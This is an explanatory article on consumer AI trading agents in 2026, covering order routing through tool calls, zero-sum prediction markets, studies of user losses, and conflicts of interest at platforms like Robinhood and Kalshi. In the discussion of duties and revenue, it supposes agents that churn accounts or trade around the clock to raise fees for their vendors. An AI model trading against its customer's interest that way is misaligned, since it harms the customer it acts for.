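# Duties of AI Trading Agents Sold to Consumers on Zero-Sum Markets

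## AI agents that trade for ordinary customers

An AI trading agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that decides on and places orders in a customer's brokerage or crypto account. The customer types instructions in ordinary language. The agent looks up prices and balances, chooses an order and sends it, either after asking the customer or on its own. Automated trading is decades old, but banks, funds and specialist firms did most of it, along with hobbyists who could write code. In 2026 several American brokers and crypto companies began offering agents to customers who cannot write code.

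Many of these agents trade shares, and some can also trade on zero-sum markets, where traders' gains and losses on each contract add up to zero before fees and less than zero after them. The plainest example is a prediction market, which sells event contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens. If a customer buys a contract for 40 cents and the event happens, the customer gains 60 cents and whoever took the other side loses 60 cents. The firm that supplies the agent may earn a fee on every such trade, and a business under the same ownership may be on the other side. This raises the question of what the agent and the firms behind it owe the customer.

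### One order from start to finish

Robinhood, an American brokerage app, publishes enough detail for an outsider to follow an order step by step. It has about 29 million customers, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a made-up share, ROAR, each time its price drops 2% or more in a day.

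The customer gives that instruction to a model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model produces text and cannot trade by itself, so it writes tool calls, which are structured requests that another program carries out. The calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard first developed at Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Robinhood's server runs each call and returns the result, which the model reads before making the next call.

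Judging by the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the ROAR order would need four or five calls. One fetches the current quote and the previous close, which the model uses to calculate whether the price has fallen far enough. Another fetches the customer's buying power. A third checks whether customers can trade the share and whether they can trade fractions of it, since $100 may not buy a whole one. The model can then simulate the order, which returns any pre-trade warnings, and finally place the real one. If the customer has chosen to approve trades, the order waits for their approval.

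After that, the order takes much the same route as one a person enters. Robinhood, the platform, sends it to a venue. For shares, this is often a wholesale market maker, a firm that fills retail orders from its own holdings and pays the broker for sending them. The market maker is then the counterparty. The customer gets a notification and sees the trade in an activity feed. On a prediction market, the order goes to an exchange instead, where the counterparty is typically a maker, a trader who has already posted a price. The customer whose agent accepts that price is the taker.

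Every order from a connected agent runs through the platform's own software, so the platform can refuse, slow, cap or record it. This is true only of the official connection. Interactive Brokers warns in its *AI Hub* that customers who link browser-based agents give them full control of the account, "without any controls or limits".

### Who earns what

The customer is what agency law calls the *principal*, the person on whose behalf someone else acts. The vendor sells or configures the agent, and the model developer supplies its language model. A customer who connects an outside agent configures it and deals directly with the developer. Robinhood is both vendor and platform for its own in-app agents. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the product before release, describes the agent as an outside firm's model (Anthropic's, during the test) together with Robinhood's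 tools, skills and memory.

Model developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, so an agent that reads and reasons more costs more to run. Roberts reports that Robinhood customers pay the standard token rate, except for one lower-end model that is free until the end of 2026. Outside data firms sell add-ons called Agent Apps. Most cost $5 to $10 a month, and one for finding options trades costs $30.

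The platform earns commissions, subscription fees, interest on money it lends to customers, and payments from market makers for customers' orders. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, so the market makers' payments are important to it. The Information reported that agents' orders might bring in less than people's orders, though some could bring in more if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate. Robinhood earns money more directly from event contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Event Contracts Reach 16.4 Billion as Crypto Volume Falls* (2026), it took in $173 million from them in the third quarter of 2026, or about a cent per contract.

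The venue charges a fee for matching the trade. The counterparty charges no fee, but makes money if the price it got was better than the contract turns out to be worth. When the counterparty is an affiliated desk, a trading business under the same ownership as the platform or venue, that profit stays in the group.

### The products on sale in 2026

Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, dates most of the early launches. The later entries below come from the brokers' own announcements and documentation.

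| Product | Available | Whose agent | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: Agents | From 31 March | Public's | Approves the agent before it starts |
| Robinhood: Agentic Trading | From 27 May | An outside agent | Funds a separate account; can disconnect the agent at any time |
| Coinbase for Agents | From 11 June | An outside agent | Caps trade size and spending |
| SoFi: Composer | From late June | SoFi's, following fixed rules | Sets the rules and can test them on past prices |
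| Robinhood Agents | By late October | Robinhood's, on a choice of models | Funds a separate account; approves each trade unless the setting is off |
| Webull: hosted connection | By early November | An outside agent | Confirms each order in Webull's own software |
| Interactive Brokers: Autonomous Trading | By early December | An outside agent | Sets how much of the account the agent may trade |

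Crypto projects also offer trading agents. Polystrat, from the project Olas, trades event contracts on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, using a wallet that the agent's owner funds.

Robinhood's in-app agents are the most likely to reach people who have never written code. When Robinhood (2026) announced them on 29 September, it said they were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers", whereas Roberts reported that all 29 million customers would get access that week. On 27 October the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that customers could now trade by agent inside the app, but he called the agent's functions there early-stage (Chinese-language transcript: 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). To set up an agent, a customer names it, opens an account for it and picks a model. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the options were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and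 Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Only a small share of customers use the agents so far. More than 150,000 had opened agentic accounts by 29 September. A review by Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it lists, put the number at about 200,000 by mid-November, or roughly 0.7% of all customers, and said their agents had traded more than $1.6 billion. Tenev put the assets in these accounts at more than $250 million in late October. That is perhaps $1,250 an account, so the typical user seems to be experimenting with a modest sum.

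The trading volume is more striking, at over six times the money in the accounts in less than six months, with balances that started from zero. The ratio is rough because the $1.6 billion in volume is "notional", which can count an option at the value of the shares behind it. The widely repeated figure of nearly 30 million a day, which Roberts describes as agents "transacting", counts uses of Robinhood's tools, including looking up a quote. That is about 200 uses a day for each of 150,000 accounts, and most of them can hardly have been trades.

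The available limits mainly cap how much an agent can lose. Robinhood confines the agent's trading to the separate account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time. In-app agents need approval for each trade by default, but the customer can switch this off. According to Finder, Robinhood was still rolling out the approval setting for outside agents in November. Although an outside agent can trade only in the separate account, it can read the balances, positions and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts.

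Interactive Brokers offers two arrangements for trading with AI. Under the older one, which it calls AI Integration, the AI drafts an instruction and the customer submits the order. Under Autonomous Trading, the agent executes trades within an "AI Partition" of the account without the customer confirming each one. The broker restricts the types of product the agent can trade there and deliberately slows its orders.

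Robinhood's planned Loops go furthest towards trading without a person present. A Loop is a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, such as checking the market each morning and buying if certain conditions hold, or searching for opportunities overnight. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops as "coming soon" at the end of October, as did Finder in mid-November. In the test version covered by the employee agreement, automations could run as often as once a minute and place one or more trades each time. With approvals off, they would continue until the tester paused or deleted them. Pausing did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. These terms were for staff, and the customer version may differ.

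### Which agents reach zero-sum venues

Robinhood's agents could not trade event contracts as of mid-November 2026. At the launch in May, they could trade only shares, and Robinhood (2026) promised to add options, crypto, event contracts and futures. Options followed within weeks and crypto from July. Finder, working from Robinhood's documentation, says agents can now buy shares, options and crypto, and lists event contracts and futures as not yet supported.

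The gap looks temporary. Blockhead's *Robinhood's AI agent push sets up prediction market battle with Polymarket* (2026) described event contracts from the first day as something agents would eventually trade. Miczulski quotes Tenev telling CNBC that "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent". Robinhood customers can already trade event contracts themselves, some of them on Rothera, the company's own exchange. Robinhood has also introduced perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts on an asset's price with no expiry date.

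Options also meet the definition of zero-sum, because whatever the buyer makes on the contract the writer loses, and vice versa. This holds even when the buyer is insuring shares held elsewhere, though a loss on the option may then be worth the protection. So Robinhood's agents already have access to one zero-sum market. Shares are different, since a company's profits can enrich all its shareholders at once. A coin bought outright is not a zero-sum contract either, because no counterparty has to pay when its price rises.

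Webull has gone further than Robinhood. It describes for developers a hosted connection that lets an AI assistant draft orders for shares, options, futures, crypto and event contracts. The customer must confirm each order in Webull's app or desktop program. Webull also offers a command-line tool, a program that takes typed commands. According to Benzinga's *Webull Launches Native Connectors For ChatGPT, Claude And Grok*, this tool trades the same products, and developers can build it into their own agents. PyPI's *Webull OpenAPI MCP Server* describes software that customers run on their own machines and that lets an assistant place, change and cancel orders in all these products. Polystrat needs no broker and trades only event contracts. Coinbase's tool is for crypto, and SoFi's executes strategies that the customer has already reviewed.

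### Discretion, and the three duties

How much an agent owes its customer depends partly on its discretion, meaning its authority to choose trades without asking the customer about each one. An instruction to buy $200 of Ford stock leaves the agent almost no discretion. The ROAR rule leaves little, because the customer has fixed the share, the amount and the trigger. Another of Robinhood's samples asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves every important choice to the agent. If the customer must approve each trade, the customer still makes the final choice, at least formally.

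American law distinguishes between human intermediaries in a similar way. A broker who only executes trades must carry out the customer's order and seek the best terms reasonably available, but need not judge whether the trade is wise. A broker who recommends a securities trade or strategy to a retail customer must, under Regulation Best Interest, act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation. An adviser who manages the account owes the customer a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to serve the customer's interest with loyalty and care, for as long as the relationship lasts. Robinhood divides these roles between subsidiaries, one registered as a broker and another as an investment adviser. It places agentic accounts with the broker as "self-directed" accounts and takes the view that hosting an agent is not advice.

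Loyalty concerns whose interest the agent serves. A loyal agent does not send an order to a venue because its vendor owns the venue, or trade more often because its vendor earns money on each trade. A disloyal agent can still make the customer money, but less than a loyal one would have made.

Disclosure is the duty to tell the customer what bears on the decision: the fees, the vendor's interest in the trade, who may be on the other side, and how such agents have performed so far. It leaves the choice with the customer, but it depends on someone reading what the firm discloses, which is doubtful for trades an agent places overnight.

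A trade or strategy is suitable if it fits the customer's means, aims and tolerance for loss. This standard applies to a series of trades as well as to each one, so it covers churning, in which someone who controls an account trades excessively to earn fees. Almost anyone with a brokerage account can afford a $10 event contract, but an agent that bought one every minute, day and night, would stake $14,400 a day.

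## What makes a trading venue zero-sum, and who loses on it

On a zero-sum venue, any money a customer's agent makes must come from another trader. This limits how much agents can make for their customers as a group, however good their models are.

### Where a winner's money comes from

Before fees, gains and losses on an event contract sum to zero because the traders put up the whole payout. If one trader buys Yes for *p* dollars and another buys No for 1 − *p*, together they put in $1, and whoever is right receives all of it. Either trader can sell to someone else before the contract settles, which passes on the remaining gain or loss without changing the total. After the venue and the brokers collect fees of *F*, the traders as a group lose *F*.

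Interest is a small exception. Kalshi, the largest American prediction market, pays customers 3% to 4% a year on their balances, according to InGame, a site that reviews prediction markets. That is about 15 cents on $50 held for a month, and the customer could earn much the same in a savings account.

A company's profits bring its shareholders money from outside the market. Levine (2026), in *The Robots Make the Predictions*, traces investors' gains to two sources, economic growth and other people's losses. Investors together earn the market's return, and those who beat it do so at the expense of those who fall short. Traders in event contracts can gain only from other people's losses.

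Day-trading shares falls in between. If shares return 7% a year, $1,000 invested for one trading day earns about 28 cents on average, and less if the agent sells after an hour. That rarely covers the cost of buying and selling, so a day-trader's profit has to come almost entirely from other traders, even though the shares themselves are not zero-sum.

Perpetual futures are strictly zero-sum. Each contract has one trader who gains if the price rises and another who gains if it falls, and the loser pays the winner's gains. To keep the contract's price close to the asset's, traders on one side also make regular "funding" payments to those on the other, and these payments also sum to zero.

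A contract for difference (CFD) is zero-sum between the customer and the dealer that sells it. Customers' gains and losses need not cancel each other out, because all the customers can lose to the dealer at once, or all can win. The dealer can buy the underlying share to cover its losses if customers win.

Both parties to an option can come out richer even though the contract is zero-sum. Suppose an investor owns a share worth $100 and sells someone the right to buy it for $110. If the price rises to $120, the investor loses $10 on the option, less whatever the buyer paid for it, but gains $20 on the share. The extra wealth comes from the rise in the share price, and the option divides it between them.

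### Why both sides may want the trade

A trade that is zero-sum in money can still reasonably satisfy both sides, because people can have good reasons to accept an expected loss. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives gives the example of an Airbnb host whose nightly rates depend on the local team reaching the playoffs. Suppose the team has a 50% chance of missing them, which would cost her $1,000 in bookings. She pays $520 for 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the team misses. Her income is then the same either way, and this costs her $20 on average. The trader on the other side earns that $20 on average for taking the risk.

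Other people trade for fun, and the column compares their losses to the price of a baseball ticket. It also suggests that a user who loses $300 in a year gets something useful for her money, because she learns whether her judgement is better or worse than the crowd's.

These reasons for trading apply only partly when an agent does the trading. An agent can hedge a customer's risk only if it has information about it, and a brokerage account does not show that its owner lets out a flat. Trades that an agent places overnight provide little entertainment, though some customers may enjoy designing the agent. Customers who trade for self-knowledge mostly learn about the agent's judgement instead, and they could learn that with very small stakes. If the agent provides neither a hedge nor enjoyment, the customer's remaining reason to trade is the hope of profit.

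### The win rate a customer needs

A customer has to cover two costs to make that profit, and the first is the fee. Kalshi's fee schedule, as filed with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, sets the taker's fee at 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), rounded up to the next cent, where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price in dollars. InGame found the same formula in force in September 2026, along with a newer fee for makers that is a quarter of the taker's.

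The second is the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay for a contract and the lowest price a seller will accept. InGame puts it at 1 to 2 cents in busy markets and 5 to 10 cents or more in thin ones. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi market on US inflation six days before the official figure came out. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72, so anyone buying both would have paid $1.04 for a guaranteed $1. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents, and anyone buying more would have paid 33 cents for the rest.

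Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, so a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth 50 cents. Makers will buy at 49 cents and sell at 51. An agent that buys 100 contracts at 51 cents pays $51 plus a $1.75 fee, or $52.75, and receives $100 if the event happens. It needs to win 52.75% of such trades to break even. Since it wins only half of them, it loses $2.75 per trade on average, about 5% of what it spent.

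If a contract is worth 10 cents and makers buy at 9 and sell at 11, an agent buying 100 contracts pays $11 plus a 69-cent fee and needs to win 11.69% of the time to break even. The fee is smaller in dollars than at 50 cents, but the average loss at fair odds rises to more than 14% of the amount paid ($1.69 on $11.69). To break even, the agent has to find events that happen 17% more often than the fair price implies, compared with 5.5% more often at 50 cents.

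The same method gives the break-even rates for other orders of 100 contracts that the customer holds until the event is decided:

| Order | Contract worth 50 cents | Contract worth 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Taker on Kalshi, 2-cent spread | 52.75% | 11.69% |
| Taker through Robinhood, 2-cent spread | 53% | 13% |
| Taker on Kalshi, 10-cent spread | 56.74% | 15.90% |
| Maker on Kalshi, 2-cent spread | 49.4% | 9.1% |

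Robinhood's figures reflect a flat fee of 2 cents a contract, half for the exchange and half for Robinhood. According to InGame, Robinhood's customers cannot post their own prices to earn a maker's discount, so they are in effect always takers. The attractive figures in the maker's row assume that someone accepts the posted price. Often nobody does, and people are most eager to accept when news has just made the price a bad one for the maker.

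A trader who sells before the event pays a second fee and the rest of the spread. An agent that buys 100 contracts at 51 cents and sells them at 49 loses $5.50, including fees, although the market has not moved. Twenty such reversals cost $110, more than double the original outlay.

### If everyone buys the same agent

Suppose every trader on the venue uses the same agent. A thousand customers trade in pairs, and each makes one 100-contract trade a day at 50 cents. The taker in each pair pays $1.75 in fees and the maker pays 44 cents, so the 500 trades cost $1,095 a day. After 30 days the customers have together lost $32,850, about $33 each. Some are ahead, but only because others have lost more than $33. A better model would not reduce the combined loss, because both sides of every trade would have it.

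Identical agents with identical information would have little reason to trade with one another. The economist Fischer Black made this point in 1986, according to the column in Advisor Perspectives, when he argued that markets need "noise" traders, who act on what they wrongly believe to be information. As a group, customers with agents can therefore profit only from people who have worse agents or none. As vendors sign up more customers, fewer such people are left to trade against, so a good record from an agent's first few hundred users is weak evidence of what it would earn for a million.

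### Who has won and lost so far

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can total the gains and losses of each wallet, the account from which a user trades. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) does this for 588 million trades with a volume of $67 billion. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which reuses the data, reports that they cover 2.48 million wallets from November 2022 to March 2026. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits.

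News reports often misstate that as the top 1% of all users, which understates the concentration. Sources disagree on how many users were profitable. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that 68.8% of users in the study lost money, whereas Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), a later discussion with three of the researchers, reports that about 40% came out ahead. On either figure, 1% of the winners is only 8,000 to 10,000 wallets, less than half a percent of the total.

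The Wall Street Journal examined 1.6 million Polymarket accounts that had traded since November 2022. Hello Rookie's *Almost Everyone Loses on Prediction Markets* reports that the Journal found that fewer than 2,000 accounts took 67% of the profits and more than 70% of users lost money. The typical user lost between $1 and $100, but the worst-off tenth lost $4,000 each on average.

*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, Bloomberg) examines the two million wallets active since the start of 2025. More than 100,000 had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had gained that much. Wallets were counted as bots if they averaged at least 50 trades on the days they were active, or made 1,000 trades in total. Together, the bots gained $131 million and everyone else lost $131 million, as expected in a zero-sum market. But 823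 accounts made most of the bots' profit, and most bots lost money.

These analyses agree partly because they all draw on the same public record. They also count wallets rather than traders, and one trader may own several, perhaps holding opposite sides of the same contract. Less is known about Kalshi because it has never released results for individual users. It told the Journal that it estimated 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one in April 2026, which means about 74% lost money. The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026) gives a similar figure of over 70% across six months. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) describes a survey in which a slightly higher share of users reported losses.

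### Being right at the wrong price

Poor forecasting does not explain these losses. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, studied 222 million trades. Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but still lost money, while automated traders did so 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million, according to his abstract as reprinted in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*

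Bots did better than casual traders because of the prices each group paid. A trader who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents a contract before fees. A trader who waits until the outcome looks likely and buys at 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even. On average, bots entered more than eight days before a contract was decided, and casual traders entered about three days before. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this timing and the rest to spreads and better execution. Among human traders, skill at forecasting and skill at getting a good price were almost unrelated.

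A vendor could truthfully advertise that its agent picks the winner in 60% of trades, and the agent could still lose money steadily by buying favourites at 70 cents. Software can be patient and quick, and traders with those qualities do better in Della Vedova's results. But the professional firms on the other side also have patient, quick software, and the Journal found that some of them have dozens of employees and their own data feeds.

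### Makers and takers

Akey and colleagues find the same divide in the types of order people use. Successful traders post prices and wait for others to accept them, and the contracts they acquire this way tend to pay out. Unsuccessful traders accept the prices on offer.

On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues could identify the maker and the taker in every trade. They examined 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using the last price of each and, where available, earlier prices at daily intervals. After fees, takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Both averages are negative, even though only one side lost money in dollar terms, because they give every purchase equal weight, whatever it cost. If a 5-cent Yes contract fails, its buyer loses 100% and the buyer of No, who paid 95 cents, gains 5.3%. The average of those returns is −47%, although the No buyer gained the same 5 cents that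 the Yes buyer lost.

Most of the losses came from cheap contracts. On average, buyers lost over 60% of their money on contracts priced at 10 cents or less and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. Economists call this tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes the favourite–longshot bias. Takers bought more of the cheapest contracts than makers did, which explains part of the gap between their returns. The example above assumed that a 10-cent contract was fairly priced, which may have been too generous.

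The bias is less dependable than those percentages suggest. Bürgi and colleagues found signs that it was weakening by 2025. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true loss could be zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. In sports, cheap contracts did not lose money. An agent that never buys longshots would avoid some bad trades, but it would still need to check each market.

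Traders often lose money by paying too much for Yes. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, an analysis of 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, finds that traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. The extra they pay covers what makers lose to better-informed traders. The Journal examined more than 35,000 contracts on whether a public figure will say a certain word and found that Yes at 50 cents won only about 40% of the time, an average loss of about 20% before fees.

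The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers lost $583.5 million across Kalshi, $371.6 million of it on sports. The institute, a think tank that favours tighter regulation of these markets, analysed more than 400 million trades made from July 2021 to May 2026. One sentence in the article mistakenly describes wealth passing from makers to takers. This contradicts the institute's own estimate, and Bürgi and colleagues also found that takers did much worse than makers on Kalshi.

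Takers' losses come to about 1.8% of the $32 billion in volume. This is far below the 31.5% in Bürgi and colleagues' study, mainly because the 1.8% figure weights trades by size, so a small bet on a 5-cent contract counts for little. It may still understate the loss per dollar staked. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count what buyers paid on Polymarket and get $24.6 billion in volume instead of $67 billion, probably because the larger figure values every contract at its $1 payout. If Kalshi's volume is counted the same way, takers lost more than 1.8 cents per dollar staked. The institute also treats all takers as ordinary users, but some takers are professionals and some ordinary users post prices, so $583.5 million is an estimate of what takers lost rather than what the public lost.

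Losses are heavier on parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* covers $7.1 billion in parlays since September 2025. Fees and losses together come to about 14% of that amount. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Roosevelt Institute's total unless losses rose steeply after May or the two estimates define losses differently.

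A loyal agent can't protect its user simply by acting as a maker. According to Investments & Wealth Review, both the biggest winners and the biggest losers on Polymarket are makers. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) helps to explain why. It covers about 24 hours of trading in Polymarket's five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin. Regular makers finished $45,300 ahead and retail accounts $66,700 behind, but 91.4% of the makers' profit arrived only when contracts paid out. Instead of safely collecting the spread, the makers were holding positions that could have gone to zero, and an agent that is slow to withdraw an outdated price would hold the wrong ones. One day in one fast market is a narrow sample, though Akey and colleagues' broader data point the same way.

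### The typical user

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* reports much milder losses. It identified the accounts behind the latest trades on ten busy events in early 2026 and followed 11,989 active accounts from 7 May to 19 June. The median user made 46 trades, spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. Of all users, 56% lost money and 44% made money.

The two findings are compatible because a median doesn't reflect the extremes, where most of the money is. Silverman and colleagues likewise found that almost half of wallets had gained or lost less than $10. Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* quotes the Washington Post's summary of Akey's data: most people lose a few dollars, and a few thousand have borne the bulk of the losses. Six weeks is also a short time for losses to build up. Pew's sample leaves out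 Polymarket's newer American platform and everyone on Kalshi.

The 11% of accounts in Pew's data that made at least 1,000 trades may be the most relevant group for agents, which could easily trade that often. The typical account in this group lost around $140, and 33% lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained that much. Their average trade was about $6, no larger than other people's. Some of these accounts are surely automated already, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it does not support the idea that trading more often makes up for a small disadvantage on each trade.

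Sources disagree on whether prediction markets are worse for users than ordinary gambling. The Roosevelt Institute cites a study in which the median prediction-market user lost 8% of the money they bet, compared with 5% for the median sportsbook user. The Post found that Polymarket users lose at about the same rate as online gamblers in Britain.

### Do all derivatives markets look like this?

The column in Advisor Perspectives accepts the Polymarket figures but calls them "meaningless" because every market of this kind produces similar ones. In 2015, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits. Among Brazilians who day-traded futures for more than 300 days, 97% lost money. Retail investors who buy options around earnings announcements lose 5% to 9% per trade. The column argues that nobody calls a marathon rigged just because most runners win nothing, and that the losers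 on prediction markets help pay for probability estimates that everyone else can use for free.

This defence of the markets is fairly persuasive. A high proportion of losers does not show that anyone cheated, and Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' results. The public may well benefit from accurate prices. But the customer whose agent supplies the losing trades pays for that benefit, and an agent is supposed to act for the customer. The comparison with futures and options can also be used against a firm that sends customers' money to a prediction market. *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* (Chepkova, 2026) likens prediction markets to leveraged retail trading, where regulators in several countries have documented for years that most accounts lose. If the results are the same, the firm can hardly claim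 that it had no reason to expect them.

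## How platforms and vendors earn money when customers lose

Some firms that handle a customer's trades earn more when the customer trades badly, and others earn money on every trade, whatever the result. An agent can serve either interest because it chooses which trades to make and how many.

### Six sources of revenue

A dealer that takes the other side of a customer's trade profits directly from the customer's losses. If the customer loses $300 and the dealer has not hedged its position, the dealer gains $300. A firm with an affiliated trading desk has a weaker interest in customer losses, because the desk can profit only from the trades it takes.

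A platform that charges a fee on each trade collects as much from a winning order as from a losing one, so its revenue depends on how much customers trade. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that firms paid this way may have a reason to support agents that run around the clock, because people trade less when they have to work and sleep.

Such a fee can still earn the platform more from some bad trades than from others. At Robinhood's flat fee of 2 cents per event contract, an agent that spends $100, including fees, on contracts offered at 51 cents gets about 189 contracts and pays $3.77 in fees. At 11 cents, it gets about 769 and pays $15.38. Robinhood and the exchange therefore earn about four times as much when the agent buys longshots, the contracts on which Kalshi's buyers have lost the largest share of their stakes.

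Market makers' payments for customers' orders reward more than activity, because market makers will pay more for orders they expect to profit from. A market maker that buys a share at $9.99 and hopes to sell it at $10.01 keeps the 2 cents only if the price doesn't fall in the meantime, so it prefers to trade with people who can't predict the price. A broker that sells these people's orders therefore gains a little from their lack of skill. This fits The Information's report that agents with predictable strategies might bring in more money than other agents.

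Some vendors add their own fee to each order. Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, lets developers of outside apps charge up to 0.1% of the value of a perpetual futures trade if the user has approved a maximum fee. Leverage makes the fee larger relative to the customer's stake. A customer who puts up $100 to hold a $1,000 position could pay $1 to open it and $1 to close it, or 2% of the stake. The vendor therefore earns more when the agent trades more often or borrows more.

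Model developers charge by the token, so they earn more when an agent checks the market more often, whether or not the customer loses money. An agent that checks every minute runs 1,440 times a day.

### A model of the conflict

A simple model shows how these interests can diverge from the customer's. Let *V* be the dollar volume a customer trades in a month and *f* the platform's fee as a share of that volume. Let *L* be the share of volume that the customer loses to other traders before fees, and *a* the share of that loss that an affiliated desk wins. Then:

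Platform's revenue = *fV* + *aLV*

Customer's loss = *fV* + *LV*

Suppose the fee is 1%, and a customer who trades $10,000 a month without an agent loses 3% of that to other traders. The table uses invented figures to compare this customer with three who use agents. Its last two columns show the platform's revenue without a desk and with a desk that wins half of what customers lose.

| Case | Volume | *L* | Customer's result | Revenue, *a* = 0 | Revenue, *a* = 0.5 |
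|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $10,000 | 3% | −$400 | $100 | $250 |
| Better trades, same volume | $10,000 | 1% | −$200 | $100 | $150 |
| Better trades, triple volume | $30,000 | 1% | −$600 | $300 | $450 |
| Winning trades, same volume | $10,000 | −2% | +$100 | $100 | $0 |

The agent in the third row trades better than the customer did, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that it cuts losses per dollar traded by two thirds. But the customer ends up $200 worse off than before, because the agent trades three times as much. The platform's fees triple as well. For a platform with a desk, revenue rises from $250 to $450, all of it from fees. The desk still earns $150, because the loss rate falls to a third while the volume triples.

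The second and fourth rows show the difference between profiting from customers' losses and profiting from their activity. A platform without a desk earns $100 whether the agent is mediocre or brilliant, so it has no reason to make the agent worse. A platform with a desk loses $100 a month when the agent improves and another $150 when it starts to win.

An agent that cuts *L* from 3% to 1% halves the customer's total cost per dollar traded, from 4% to 2%, so the customer benefits as long as volume less than doubles. A platform without a desk earns more from any increase in volume, so a 50% rise would benefit both. With a desk, the platform's revenue per dollar traded drops from 2.5% to 1.5%, which gives it a reason to prefer the worse agent unless the better one raises volume by more than two thirds.

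A platform's managers might reply that customers who lose everything stop paying fees, and the model partly supports this. Suppose a customer deposits $2,000 and trades until it is gone. Each dollar of volume costs *f* + *L*, so the deposit pays for $2,000 ÷ (*f* + *L*) of volume. With a 1% fee and a 3% loss rate, the customer trades $50,000 and pays $500 in fees. If the loss rate falls to 1%, the customer trades $100,000 and pays $1,000, so a patient platform should want its customers to lose money to other traders more slowly.

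But the customer loses $2,000 in both cases, and the busy agent in the third row loses it in a little over three months instead of five. A dealer that keeps every trade has even less reason to wait, because it collects the whole $2,000 whatever the loss rate, and collects it sooner when the agent is worse.

### The dispute over Kalshi Trading

Kalshi owns a trading business, Kalshi Trading, that posts prices on Kalshi's exchange. Customers in several lawsuits compare the trading business to the house in a casino.

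Crystal Pelayo and six other customers sued Kalshi in a New York federal court on 26 November 2025 (*Complaint—Class Action*, 2025). They allege that Kalshi Trading and partners such as Susquehanna, a large trading firm, bet against customers whose bets stray from Kalshi's own estimate of the odds, according to Front Office Sports' *Kalshi Hit With Nationwide Class Action Over ‘Illegal Sports Betting’*. A Kalshi spokesperson called the suit "meritless fiction".

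In *Class Action Complaint*, Hallman and four other customers (2026) contrast Kalshi's ownership of the desk with the public statement by Sara Slane, a Kalshi executive, that "We don't win by people losing." They allege that when too few customers want one side of a bet, a Kalshi affiliate takes that side and keeps the money if the customer loses.

In Illinois, *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, by Josephson and three other customers (2026), adds that Kalshi mentions the desk only in fine print, as a participant "just like everyone else". It also gives an example of a parlay, which Kalshi calls a combo, whose three parts had odds of 57%, 51% and 75%. If the three events are independent, the combined odds are 21.8%, and a $10 bet should pay about $45.90. Kalshi's screen showed $41, which is over 10% less. If one event makes another more likely, as often happens within a single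 game, $41 could be a fair payout.

These plaintiffs overreach when they treat Kalshi's clearing house as a bettor. A clearing house collects from the losing side of every trade and pays the winning side, so it gains nothing from the customer's loss. The plaintiffs accept elsewhere that clearing leaves Kalshi with no meaningful risk on the event. Their argument about the trading desk is stronger, because the desk can win a customer's money.

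Soon after Pelayo and the others sued, Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote on X that such affiliates are a common and regulated way to make sure customers find someone to trade with (O'Boyle, 2025, *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’*). She said Kalshi Trading works as a separate team, gets no preferential access or advantageous treatment, and is "not profitable". It accounted for less than 6% of the volume makers traded on sports that November, a share O'Boyle puts at up to $310 million.

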